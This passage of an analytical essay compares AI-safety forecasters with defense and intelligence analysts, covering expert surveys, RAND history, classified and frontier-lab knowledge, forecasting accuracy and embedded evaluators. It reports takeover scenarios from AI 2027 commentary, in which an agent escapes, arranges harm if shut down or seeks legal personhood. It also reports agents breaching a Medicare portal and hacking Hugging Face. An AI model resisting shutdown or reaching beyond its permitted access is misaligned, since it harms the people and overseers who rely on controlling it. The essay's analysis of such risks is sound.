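Yudkowsky (2007) also warns against the opposite mistake. *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment in which 68 percent of people thought President Reagan was more likely to do two particular things than to do one of them. Each added detail makes a story less probable, even when it makes the story more convincing. A defense analyst could fairly make this objection to *AI 2027*, which includes stolen weights and a 6–4 vote. The broader claim that people will lose control does not require those details. How much to discount that claim depends on whether its steps have a common cause, and people who already see AI as an agent are more likely to think the steps do.

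### Whether knowledge makes AI experts worry

If these ideas persuade people who learn them, experts who know them should be more worried than experts who don't. Field's 2025 survey, which found two camps among AI experts, is a partial test. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The respondents least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

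Familiarity was only weakly related to respondents' views. The strongest correlation, 0.30 in size, was between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Familiarity accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in those answers. Most respondents thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and familiarity had almost no connection with whether they thought so.

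Respondents rated several claims from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages show where the professions differed:

| Claim | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
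| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups' views were closest on self-preservation, which is central to Omohundro's argument. Half of all respondents expected such drives to emerge, including many who did not know the technical term. The groups disagreed much more about whether people could switch the system off and whether current methods lead to AGI. At most ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship, so their averages are only suggestive.

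The academics and engineers knew more about some of the field's standard techniques than the safety researchers did, but they were less inclined to think that these techniques would produce AGI. Some rejected trend extrapolation outright. After reading a passage that relied on it, one wrote that the same logic would eventually predict transistors too small to be physically possible. Training in machine learning therefore doesn't by itself lead people to expect AGI from current methods or to trust forecasts based on trends. People who already think that the trend in METR's graphs measures something general find the graphs persuasive.

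Field suggests that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Selection explains the correlation between unfamiliarity and skepticism at least as well, since people who worry about AI seek out the literature on it, and a fellowship in AI safety attracts people who are already concerned. One part of the survey could distinguish these explanations, because Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI. The warnings did not significantly change respondents' views compared with the article.

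This is evidence against a large, quick effect of knowledge, but the test was small. The passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. Years of study could still change minds even if a single passage does not. Most forecasters chose to study these subjects, though, so even a lifelong record of their reading would make it hard to tell whether the study shaped their views or people already inclined to those views chose to study.

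### Disagreement among people who share these assumptions

People who accept both the trends and the theory of agents still disagree about a lot. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one researcher's views and not the institute's, endorses the scenario's main conclusion. It also says that AI will probably kill or displace everyone within years, and that the race ending is the only realistic one.

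The disagreements start with how the AI would behave. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 stays in its data center because it has no need to escape. The commentator thinks it would break out and arrange for something bad to happen if anyone shut it down, because it would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might vote against it. If a scandal did lead to a shutdown, it might campaign for legal personhood and find a country willing to host it. Both predictions follow from the claim that an agent will try to avoid shutdown, but they differ over whether hiding or escaping is safer, which depends on the chance of getting caught. Bostrom warned that we could use instrumental convergence to identify an agent's likely aims and still find its actions hard to predict.

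They also disagree about the AI's goals. The commentator accepts that a model might come to value success for its own sake, as Agent-4 does, but thinks early AGI is more likely to have a jumble of desires, as people do.

Many of the other objections concern politics and institutions. The commentator expects several American companies to stay close together instead of one leading by months, and thinks China could match or overtake them by August 2027. In the slowdown ending, governments coordinate far better than the commentator thinks they could, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping take misalignment surprisingly seriously. The commentator writes that concern about misalignment "loads extremely heavily on priors" and that leaders used to managing people will want better oversight of the AI rather than a different kind of mind. Machine learning and decision theory don't help much with such questions,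 and a specialist on Chinese politics might know more about them than anyone at MIRI.

### RAND's game theorists

Defense analysts used this mathematics before AI safety existed. Von Neumann, whose theorem Omohundro relies on, was a consultant to RAND. In 1950, two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the game later known as the prisoner's dilemma. RAND also developed systems analysis, which compares whole strategies by their costs and results. Albert Wohlstetter used it in the early 1950s to show that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy many American bombers at their overseas bases.

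Thomas Schelling, who spent a year at RAND in the late 1950s, analyzed how mutual fear of attack can cause violence that neither side wants. In his example, an armed homeowner meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because the other might be about to. Herman Kahn estimated the deaths and recovery times from nuclear wars that other people refused to think about. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, questioned the kind of consistency that Omohundro expects of a rational agent. He imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, and Ellsberg argued in 1961 that such people were not necessarily being unreasonable.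 A modern analyst who refuses to estimate the probability of losing control of AI could cite him.

RAND employed both game theorists and AI researchers. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw worked there in the 1950s when they and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. Having both groups in one organization did not produce a school of thought about machines escaping control.

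The main reason is probably that RAND's strategists applied their theory to governments. Their players were Washington and Moscow, which had cities to lose and could therefore bargain, and weapons were things the players used. Kahn came closest to the forecasters' worry with his Doomsday Machine, a computer that would automatically destroy the world if the Soviet Union crossed a certain line. He argued against building one, partly because nobody could control it. But the machine had no aims of its own and was dangerous because it would carry out its instructions. Decision theory describes how an agent chooses without specifying what counts as an agent, and few people in 1960 had a reason to include a computer. Early programs such as the Logic Theorist were far too limited for anyone to fear, and nobody had a graph like METR's from which to estimate how soon that might change.

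Strategists had also seen extrapolation fail. In the late 1950s, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In September 1961, it cut its estimate of launchers then in place to between 10 and 25. An analyst who learned that history might question the source of a steep projection.

The RAND case is a limited test of the effects of training, because today's analysts were not all trained in the tradition of Schelling and Kahn. During the 1960s, systems analysis became a Pentagon budgeting tool, and the Vietnam War damaged the method's reputation. By 2011, very few of the national security officials in Avey and Desch's survey had mainly scientific training. Many analysts may reason differently from RAND's early strategists because they never learned that way of reasoning.

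Still, the early strategists knew the mathematics and did not draw the forecasters' conclusions, so training in decision theory cannot be enough to produce those conclusions. A person also has to believe that a machine could be one of the players. RAND's recent work on AGI suggests that this belief matters more than the mathematics. In Root's game-theoretic study of the race, for example, the players are still states, and misalignment is a risk they face.

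## Secret information: classified assessments and frontier-lab knowledge

The two groups could also disagree because they know different secrets. Some defense analysts hold security clearances and read intelligence reports that most AI-safety forecasters may not see. Some forecasters used to work at AI companies, or have friends there, and may hear about models before their public release. Hardly anyone has access to both kinds of secret, so most of the evidence concerns one or the other.

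| | Classified assessments | Frontier-lab knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Foreign AI programs, theft of AI systems, leaders' intentions | Unreleased models, training results, incidents inside the company |
| **How fast it ages** | Over years for buildings and long-standing aims, faster for a rival's technical progress | Often within months, once the company releases the model or a competitor catches up |
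| **Who can check it** | Cleared colleagues, allied agencies and legislative oversight committees | Company staff, a few outside evaluators and, after a release, everyone |

### What spies can learn about AGI

Joseph Nye, who chaired the US National Intelligence Council in the 1990s, distinguished secrets from mysteries. Secrets are facts that somebody is hiding, so a spy or a satellite can find them, while mysteries are questions that nobody can answer yet.

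AGI involves both secrets and mysteries. The secrets include whether China has a hidden data center, how many restricted chips it has smuggled in, and whether its hackers have copied an American model. Intelligence agencies are good at answering some such questions. Satellite photographs were the main reason American estimates of Soviet missile launchers fell so sharply in 1961. The date of AGI is a mystery, and so is whether an AGI would pursue goals of its own. Chinese officials don't know the answers either, so stealing their files would only reveal what they believe.

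Leaders' intentions are somewhere in between. A transcript of a Politburo meeting could help settle the argument over whether Beijing would ever sign the deal in *AI 2040*, if Chinese leaders have already made up their minds.

Secret reports may influence analysts more through their subject than through any particular fact. Intelligence agencies gather information mainly about foreign governments and armed groups, so someone who reads their reports every day reads mostly about rivals. That could help explain why analysts picture AGI in the hands of states. It would not explain why IST's respondents thought an escape from human control would rarely lead to mass death, because spying cannot reveal how often that would happen.

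Intelligence agencies publish some of their conclusions. In June 2026, agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The warning was about hackers and critical systems and does not show what the agencies privately think about AGI.

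### The secrecy heuristic

People can overrate information because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments that tested this in the context of American foreign policy.

In the first experiment, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and decided whether to support four foreign politicians. They read one favorable and one unfavorable fact about each. The researchers told some participants that the unfavorable facts were classified and the favorable ones public, and told the others the reverse. Support averaged 2.53 on a five-point scale when the unfavorable facts were described as classified and 3.01 when the favorable facts were described that way, according to a press article, *How secrecy can distort data* (2013).

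In the second experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. One paper came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, and the researchers described one of them as formerly secret. Students rated the council's paper 8 out of 11 for quality when they thought it had been secret, and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. The overall difference between "secret" and "public" papers was smaller, 7.46 against 6.93, as Richey (2013) reports in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*

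The third experiment used a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. According to the researchers, quoted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013), people who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and also judged the council's decisions to be wiser.

Dick Heuer, a CIA veteran known for his work on the psychology of intelligence analysis, objected to calling this a bias. In a comment on Richey's article, he asked for evidence that a classified report is less likely to be accurate than a newspaper story about the same event. Another commenter answered that the experiments changed only the label on the same information. Both points are reasonable. Governments can learn things that newspapers can't, and officials may write more frankly in private, so the label is some evidence of quality for a reader who can't check the content.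 It becomes a source of error when readers could check the content but rely on the label instead.

Readers can often check claims about AI. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, so a public test of one may be a better guide to Chinese progress than a classified report about the company that made it. The experiments did not test working analysts, who see secret documents every day and may be less impressed by them. The experiments also did not test rumors from AI companies, which forecasters could just as easily overrate because they are secret.

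### The 30 percent claim

A popular story among people who study forecasting is that superforecasters who read only public news beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30 percent. This suggests that classified information helps forecasters very little.

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters." In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average analyst who could read intercepts.

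The claim reached AI-safety forecasters early. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2019) quoted a statement that the project had beaten a market of professional analysts "by 25 or 30 percent". That version credits the whole project, not just its superforecasters. Kokotajlo also warned that questions about world politics a few months ahead provide no direct evidence about the long-range AI events that interested AI Impacts.

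The claim is based on error scores of about 0.15 for the project and 0.23 for the analysts, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb. These are Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a probability and what happened. In the simplest version, someone who gives an event a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the project's was about 35 percent lower than the analysts'.

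But the two sides combined their forecasts in different ways. The analysts traded on a prediction market inside the government's classified network, whose price served as their joint forecast. The volunteers stated probabilities directly, and an algorithm combined them, giving more weight to people with good records. It then pushed the result toward 0 or 100 percent ("extremizing"). This often helps because people who each have part of the evidence tend to be too cautious. If several people say 70 percent for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify 85 or 90.

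Arb's review separates the effect of the algorithm from the rest:

| How the volunteers combined their forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| The project's best algorithm | Error about 35 percent lower |
| The volunteers' own prediction market | About the same |
| A simple average | Notably worse |

The researchers picked the best algorithm after seeing the results, although several others came within 2 percent of it. They also had no score for superforecasters alone, because the winning forecasts came from both regular forecasters and superforecasters, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. The comparison covered 139 questions, and fewer than a fifth had closed when Ignatius published his column, so he may have relied on other data.

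The classified and unclassified markets were roughly equally accurate, and comparing them is the fairest test of whether secret information improves forecasts. The result suggests that classified information gave the analysts little advantage on these questions. Alternatively, it may have given them an advantage that their market's prices didn't reflect. One commenter on the review, who had co-written a paper on forecasting for Perry World House, noted that a classified market has few traders, which makes its prices less reliable. Analysts may also have bet for fun on subjects outside their specialty.

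The tournament's questions were mostly about events that would become public within a year, such as whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill anyone. Spies have their biggest advantage on questions whose answers stay hidden, such as whether a rival has a secret AI project, and a tournament can't score those questions until the secret comes out.

### The accuracy of real intelligence forecasts

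Analysts look better in studies of the forecasts they make in their ordinary work. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011, mainly about the Middle East. The unit used numerical probabilities, which is unusual. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

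Ninety-four percent of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this with a formula that moved the forecasts further from 50 percent, and the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The analysts had learned nothing new, so this is further evidence that arithmetic alone can produce a large improvement like the one in the tournament.

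No one without a clearance answered the same questions, so the study cannot show how much of the accuracy came from secret information. Some of the accuracy probably came from easy questions, since most countries don't start a war in any given six months. In Policy Options, Mandel himself warned against both declaring victory for the intelligence community and explaining the good result away.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines a problem closer to an AGI race. Between 1957 and 1966, American agencies made close to 200 assessments of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 percent of those that Miller could test were correct. The assessments went from highly inaccurate to highly accurate over the period, and Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early mistakes.

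Agencies might learn to judge AI programs in the same way, but they would need clear results to learn from. A nuclear test shows the world that a program has succeeded, and there is no agreed equivalent for AGI. If the AI Futures Project is right about the pace of progress, agencies may also not have time to make many mistakes.

A third study seemed to show that prediction markets are more accurate than intelligence reports. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner took 99 questions from American reports and posted them on the classified market. They also asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probabilities that the reports implied. The market's average error was 0.188, compared with 0.252 for the estimates from the reports.

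Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalyzed their data and disagreed. The five analysts had also made their own forecasts before reading each report, and these were about as accurate as the market's, with an error of 0.194. Their interpretations of the reports closely followed their own opinions, so the experiment may have measured those opinions more than the accuracy of the reports.

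The analysts' own error fell to 0.150 after they had read the reports. Everyone in the study had a clearance, so this is its only result that bears on the value of secrets. It's hard to interpret, because the analysts could also use news that appeared after the reports came out.

Better evidence would require agencies to track the accuracy of their forecasts, which they seldom do. Abbot Smith, a CIA official, admitted in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, an article the agency later declassified, that people always asked for his record and that his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing". Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that American agencies struggled throughout the 2010s to use crowd forecasts in their reports, although they had paid to develop two systems for producing them. Officials who answer quickly, without a formal process, tend to be overconfident,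 so the Canadian results may not apply to what a cleared official says about AGI in casual conversation.

### What secrecy is good for

Secrecy can be useful even if it does little for accuracy. Rovner (2020) argues in *The Blessings of Secrecy* that advisers are more honest with leaders when the public can't hear them, and that leaders accept bad news more easily when it won't damage them politically. If so, classified assessments of AGI might be franker than published think-tank reports.

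Secrecy can also help rivals get along. Rovner says Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s partly because openness would have exposed Iraq's weakness and given its enemies targets. A government may hide what it knows about another country's weapons program so that neighbors don't start their own. A US president who learned that China was close to AGI could have a similar reason to keep quiet, because an announcement might speed up the race.

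These are good arguments for keeping some secrets, but if officials would hide alarming evidence to keep a race calm, their silence should do little to reassure outside forecasters. Rovner accepts that officials also use secrecy to cover up blunders, and that in a democracy those who want secrecy bear the burden of proof.

### What people inside AI companies see first

Staff at an AI company see a model's abilities while the company is still testing it. They also see training results that never appear in a product announcement, such as pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before the company teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be.

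On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had released OpenAI's figures the month before. Pachocki had proposed that companies use loss to limit their own progress until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan says companies rarely share such data.

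In the same article, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In March 2025, Willison (2025) had quoted a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to say that its Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

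The correction matters for the forecasters' own proposal in *AI 2040* to publish AI research, which assumes that inspectors would be watching every cluster of computers large enough to make dangerous use of it. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) argues that if leading models need this little computing power, unwatched clusters could become dangerous soon. Another user replied that a claim about "most" models doesn't rule out that Anthropic's strongest ones used more. If backslashN's worry is justified, a fact that Anthropic's staff had known for months weakens a plan that outsiders spent much of the year debating.

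Better training methods matter to intelligence agencies because they reduce the computing power an AI program needs, and computing power is the part of a program that agencies can most easily count. A 10^26-operation training run takes roughly 100 days on about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, and a data center that large is hard to hide. If better methods cut the requirement by a factor of ten, 3,000 chips would be enough, and they could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better methods, which satellites can't photograph, although he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

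Companies can also usually find out before anyone else when their systems misbehave. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent that hack. Delays like these can happen because a company is slow to notice a problem or slow to disclose it, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

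Of all the knowledge labs hold, incidents should interest both groups most. Forecasters see them as early evidence about loss of control, and they are also security breaches for the government whose system an agent has entered. An analyst judging the risk from AI agents in August 2026 would not have known about the Medicare case, however good their training and reasoning.

In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies. It proposed publishing how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

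### Whether insiders forecast AI better

There is very little evidence on whether people at AI companies predict AI progress better than informed outsiders do. A good test would ask both groups the same questions before a model's release and score the answers afterward, but no one appears to have published one. Arb's review suggests, with only 40 percent confidence, that expertise in machine learning could help a lot in forecasting AI. Experts also don't necessarily have inside access, since many work at universities.

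Insiders have done somewhat better on individual predictions. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. After AI's recent successes in mathematics, that date looks much closer to the truth than the AI researchers' median forecast of 2047. The leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees, however. Plenty of outsiders also expected rapid progress, and AI companies have reasons besides inside knowledge to predict it.

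Kokotajlo's record is evidence that inside access isn't necessary for accurate forecasting. He wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, and correctly anticipated American export controls on AI chips and models that reason step by step in writing. *AI 2027*, which he wrote after leaving, predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, said that *Situational Awareness* relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

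Technical secrets lose their value quickly. At the two growth rates METR has reported, the length of task that the best models can complete grows 13- to 48-fold in two years. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and anything an employee knew about an unreleased model then is now either public or obsolete, because anyone can use a far better one.

Knowledge of how a company behaves lasts longer. A former employee may know whether managers delayed a release when the safety team objected, or what they said privately about their public promises. Such knowledge informs the scenes in *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain's leaders argue about Agent-4. It also goes out of date as executives leave and governments get involved, and two years is a long time at a company that has grown as fast as OpenAI. Former employees can keep up through friends who still work there, but then they are relying on rumors, and some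 have signed agreements that limit what they can say.

New information from inside AI companies changes forecasts. In November, Lifland and colleagues began to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher sooner, partly because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. The estimate did not noticeably change their view of what a misaligned AI would do afterward, which they had settled long before from public arguments.

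### The cryptography disclosure

In December 2026, AI companies' secrets became a matter for intelligence agencies. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that separate tests of their unreleased models had exposed flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

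Anthropic had published similar research on July 28. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could explain its methods and let cryptographers check them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that neither company named the affected algorithms in December and that both will keep their methods private. As AI becomes more capable, more of the most informative results may be too dangerous to publish, which would widen the gap between what insiders and everyone else know.

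The public first heard about the discovery from the government, whose message was confusing. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), stated that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both statements could be true, for example if an attack is still difficult but an enemy could save encrypted messages now and read them later, but outsiders could not tell whether they were. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the companies coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

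Some people outside the two companies have been able to check the findings. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A forecaster without a clearance has to rely on such confirmations. They show that unreleased models can do important original research but not how much human help the models had, and both facts would be useful for predicting AGI.

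The secret may not last. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that labs outside the United States are also doing research, and anyone with a good enough model can find the flaws. An intelligence agency that learns of such a flaw first can protect its own country's systems, and might also use it to read other countries' messages. Defense analysts have long faced that dilemma with ordinary software flaws. Forecasters are more likely to treat the episode as a measure of AI progress. Both reactions would be reasonable, and the two groups would still ask different questions if they saw the full details.

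### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check some lab secrets without publishing them, as METR was already doing on a small scale. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), its staff used a draft of an internal review, Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of Anthropic's report with five passages omitted from the public version. They tried to mark every conclusion that depended on nonpublic evidence, so readers could at least see where they had to trust METR.

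In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports and ask for publication to be delayed.

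Delays matter more in AI than in most fields. At METR's faster rate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about 60 percent in three months, so a report held back that long would describe outdated systems. An agreed scope also limits evaluators, who may miss a problem in a part of the company they have no right to examine.

Even so, these arrangements could reduce disagreement more than a company's own announcements do. Ruth, the imaginary analyst who gave such announcements no weight, would have reason to take METR's confirmation seriously if METR could have published the opposite result. Many evaluators are worried about AI, so she might still wonder whether they would notice reassuring evidence as readily as alarming evidence. Evaluators with different expectations, including some with a background in defense, could check for that.

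Intelligence agencies have no comparable public arrangement for their assessments of AGI. Legislators on oversight committees can read classified reports, but they can't publish what they find without the government's permission or a political fight. A defense analyst can therefore read METR's findings about Anthropic, but a forecaster who hears from an official that China has a secret AGI project can't check the claim.

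## Whom each group writes for

Two people with the same secret information and the same beliefs could write very different reports if they expected different readers. An audience effect, narrowly defined, changes what a writer includes, leaves out or stresses, but not what the writer believes. Ruth, the imaginary analyst who sees a 5 percent chance that people will permanently lose control of AI, might not mention that risk in a memo on chip exports, because the official who reads the memo can do nothing about it. She might then spend an evening arguing about it on an internet forum. Neither text would be dishonest. If years of writing such memos lowered her estimate to 1 percent, that change in belief would be an effect of training or career pressure instead.

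### What an official can use

Defense analysts usually write for officials who have little time, fixed legal powers and a duty to prepare for more than one outcome. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that these officials rarely choose their own agenda. George W. Bush had planned to reduce American commitments abroad before the September 11 attacks. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions pulled him back. Joe Biden wanted a stable relationship with Russia, which then invaded Ukraine. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms they might take.

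Chorev and Predd want officials to prepare for AI whether they are "bullish or bearish" about it, because a crisis could come this decade or even during the current presidential term. Their argument doesn't depend on a date for AGI or a probability of disaster, so a writer with strong views on both could make the same argument without revealing them.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman take a similar approach in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They write that "Washington does not need another prediction about the AI age" and set out eight possible worlds instead. In June, Britain's Government Office for Science published its own set of scenarios for policymakers, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In *Planning and Preparedness*, RAND asks about "no regret" investments, which would be worth making even if a particular risk never appeared.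 RAND also runs "Day After AGI" exercises in which participants play the kind of readers it writes for. They act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and have to recommend a response to a crisis.

Planning for several outcomes makes sense for someone who has to act. An official may prefer a measure that works fairly well whenever AGI arrives over one that works very well only if AGI arrives in 2028, even if 2028 is the most likely year. But a set of scenarios doesn't show how likely its authors think each one is. "The AGI Coup" is one of RAND's eight, and a reader cannot tell whether the authors give it a 1 percent or a 30 percent chance.

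### The research officials find useful

Avey and Desch, whose survey found that few officials both knew and trusted Waltz's realism, also asked which kinds of research help policymakers. They contacted 915 people who had held senior national security positions between 1989 and 2009, and about 210 answered this question.

| Kind of research | Very useful | Not very useful or not useful at all |
|---|---|---|
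| Area studies (research on particular regions) | 66% | 3% |
| Contemporary case studies | 60% | 3% |
| Historical case studies | 54% | 4% |
| Policy analysis | 53% | 6% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% | 30% |
| Operations research | 16% | 36% |
| Theoretical analysis | 5% | 45% |
| Formal models | 4% | 59% |

AI-safety forecasters rely mainly on trend lines, models of AI progress and a theoretical argument about agents, which are all in the lower half of this table. Historical comparisons, such as RAND's between a frightened Beijing and Japan before Pearl Harbor, are much closer to what officials said they wanted. An analyst writing for officials would therefore have good reason to put a formal model in an appendix, even if the analyst found it convincing.

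The officials' written comments were just as discouraging. Asked for examples of unhelpful research, one named any paper longer than 10 to 15 pages, and another named anything that tries to predict how governments behave in the aggregate. Several dismissed game theory, yet others praised Thomas Schelling, one of its best-known practitioners. Schelling explained his ideas in prose, with examples such as an armed burglar, so officials may have objected more to how game theory was presented than to its mathematics.

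More education would not necessarily change officials' preferences. LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014) quotes Avey and Desch's later paper, which found that the gap between scholars' methods and officials' needs was widest among the highest-ranking officials. The gap also tended to be wider among better-educated officials, perhaps because people who know advanced techniques also know the limits of those techniques.

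The survey has limits too. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* (2015) notes that most respondents were fairly senior and came from the Defense Department, although junior staff often do the reading. It also says that defense and intelligence agencies pay for plenty of quantitative research. The answers are also 15 years old. In the 2022 survey by Avey and colleagues, 48 percent of officials listed internet news among their three main sources on international affairs, while 20 percent listed academic books and articles. Officials will therefore probably see a newspaper story about an AI agent that hacks a company before they see a METR graph.

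### Probabilities in words

American intelligence analysts have a written standard for telling officials how likely something is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), gives them two sets of seven terms, ties each term to a range of probabilities, and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
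|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These words could make a disagreement about AI look larger or smaller than it is. The median IST respondent's 33 percent chance of AI operating outside human control becomes "unlikely". Most respondents' estimates for a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people, typically 1 to 5 percent, become "almost no chance" or "remote", and a busy official might stop reading there. Kokotajlo's 70 percent chance of catastrophic harm becomes "likely", the same word an analyst would use for 56 percent. The scale has no term for probabilities below 1 percent, the range in which a majority of the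 respondents put human extinction.

The directive offers some protection against this problem. In it, ODNI tells analysts to examine alternative explanations and futures, particularly when an improbable event could have very serious results, and to name signs that would change their estimates. ODNI also has them separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the evidence, and forbids putting both in one sentence, as in "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely". The flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs used confidence statements without explaining what they meant, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University.

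Analysts must put their main message first and make their work relevant to its users, but they may not distort a judgment to suit an audience or a policy. They can therefore change the emphasis for a reader but not the estimate, which is roughly the difference between an audience effect and dishonesty.

These rules apply to the intelligence agencies but not to RAND or the war colleges, and even the agencies may not follow them closely. A former analyst writes in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he had written or edited used the official scale. Analysts often wrote "likely" or "unlikely" without meaning a particular range. A forecaster who converts such a word into a percentage may be adding precision that the analyst never intended.

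### Why forecasters write stories

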